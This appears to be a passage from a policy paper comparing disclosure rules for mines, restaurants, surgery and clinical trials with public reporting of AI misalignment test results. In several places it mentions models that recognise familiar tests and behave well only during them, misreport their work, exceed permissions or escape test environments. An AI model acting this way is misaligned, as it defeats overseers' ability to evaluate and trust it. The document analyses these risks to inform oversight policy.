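Registration may have changed what researchers reported more than how well their treatments worked. That would still matter, because doctors could stop prescribing drugs that did not help. An AI developer could similarly register its misalignment tests, including what would count as a failure, before running them on a new model. This would make it harder to replace a deception test that went badly with one that went well. The frameworks that the state laws require developers to publish only partly serve this purpose.

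Registration also took a long time to become normal. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which combined 19 studies covering 5,144 trials, estimated that the registered share rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* found that 36% of completed trials from 2007, the year the results database opened, had posted results, compared with 8.7% to 24.5% in earlier years. The median time to post results fell from 29 months for 2007 trials to 10 months in 2020. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, so it is too early to judge its eventual effects from a lack of visible results.

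### When disclosure changed conduct

The studies suggest that disclosure changes what people do when four conditions hold: outsiders can compare the measure, an audience can reward or punish the result, someone independent checks it, and there is little room to manipulate it. Nobody has tested these conditions against one another, and a different set of studies might suggest others. The table applies the four conditions to each case and to misalignment findings.

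| Case | Comparable measure | Audience able to respond | Who checks | Ways to manipulate the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Serious citations | Investors | Federal inspectors | Persuading inspectors to be lenient |
| Restaurants | Letter grade | Diners | County inspectors | Getting a score rounded up to an A |
| Heart surgery | Adjusted death rate | Patients and their doctors | State agencies | Avoiding sicker patients |
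| Workplaces | Fine above a cutoff | Workers | Federal inspectors | Hiding violations from inspectors |
| Clinical trials | Result on a declared outcome | Doctors and other researchers | Anyone who reads the register | Registering late or not at all |
| Misalignment findings | None in common use | Customers, staff and investors if public, officials if not | Mostly the developer | Choosing which tests to run or report |

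The heart surgery report cards met the first three conditions reasonably well but still hurt sicker patients, because surgeons could manipulate their scores. A rule that makes misalignment results public and comparable could also do harm if developers can still choose the tests.

The table does not show that the mines, restaurants and workplaces already had to meet safety standards, which inspectors could enforce. Mine inspectors could fine a company or close a mine, and Los Angeles County closed restaurants that scored below 60 twice in a row. Because disclosure added publicity to an existing duty to act, the studies provide little evidence about what happens when a government requires disclosure without setting a standard, which is largely what California and New York have done.

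### How misalignment findings compare

Developers have no common measure of misalignment, and they differ in which tests they include in their system cards and how much they reveal. Even one company's models can be hard to rank. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of unauthorized attacks and worse on another, a difference that a single alignment grade would hide.

Regulators could require every developer to run the same tests, which would make the results easier to compare. But developers could train their models to pass. An inspector can still find a restaurant kitchen dirty, whereas a model might recognize a familiar test and behave well only during it. Changing the tests regularly and keeping some secret would help, but it would also make results harder to compare from year to year.

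Even a reliable measure has to reach people who can act on it. Revenue at Los Angeles restaurants did not respond to hygiene scores until customers could see them. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a post on the health blog Healthcare Economist, concludes from two studies that medical report cards change providers' behavior only when they are public. This is evidence against relying on confidential reports, but a hospital receiving a private report card does not face the same pressure as a developer reporting to a regulator. The AI Office has the powers to respond to a confidential Model Report, while Cal OES can do much less with an internal-use summary.

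People who read published findings would have mixed motives. Business customers might avoid a model that misreports its work, but they might also prefer one that persists with difficult tasks, even if it sometimes exceeds its permissions. People whose systems a model could attack may have no dealings with the developer. Investors could become more important because OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public. The mine study suggests that putting safety findings in financial reports might get investors' attention even when the same facts are already in a system card, if the findings are specific enough to use.

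Verification is weaker for frontier AI than in any of the cases involving inspectors. Federal mine inspectors write the citations themselves, and they must visit underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice. AI developers usually run their own tests, choose the outside evaluators and decide what those evaluators can see. The EU Code reduces this problem for its signatories by requiring independent evaluation, with some exceptions.

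Independent checks can also be unreliable. In *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, Ho concluded that inspectors in New York differed too much from one another for the city's grades to be reliable. Testing a model for deception requires more judgment than checking a refrigerator's temperature, so two evaluators could easily disagree.

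Manipulation is the most worrying condition because developers can choose which version of the model to test, which test to run and how many attempts to make. A duty to report may also lead them to skip a test altogether. When a surgeon turns away a risky patient, somebody outside the hospital usually knows that the patient exists, but a skipped test may leave no trace outside the company.

### Few companies, new models and rare disasters

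Statistical comparisons like these need many similar organizations. The mine study included more than 26,000 mines, and Los Angeles County alone had about 20,000 restaurants. There are too few large AI developers for such comparisons, so researchers will probably have to rely on internal documents and detailed histories of particular decisions. But disclosure might work better with so few companies, because journalists and regulators can follow each one closely.

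AI models also change much faster than mines. An inspector can count the same kinds of violation at the same mine for years, but a developer may replace its model within months. If tests find less deception in the new model, the cause could be better training, an easier test or a greater ability to hide deception. A model may also leave the market before a disclosure rule affects its developer's conduct.

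The most serious harms from misalignment may be very rare, which would make it hard to tell whether reporting duties reduce them. Mine injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a 13% fall, but Ho and colleagues could not determine whether restaurant grades reduced illness, even with hundreds of hospital admissions a year. Nobody can measure a reduction in AI catastrophes if none has happened. Researchers would have to count smaller failures, such as agents escaping their test environments, and assume that whatever prevents those also prevents disasters.

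A 13% reduction in mining injuries spares many people from harm every year, whereas a 13% reduction in the chance of a catastrophe would be worth having but would leave most of the danger in place. Investors may put little pressure on developers to remove the rest, because they can lose no more than they invested, while everyone else could lose far more in a catastrophe.
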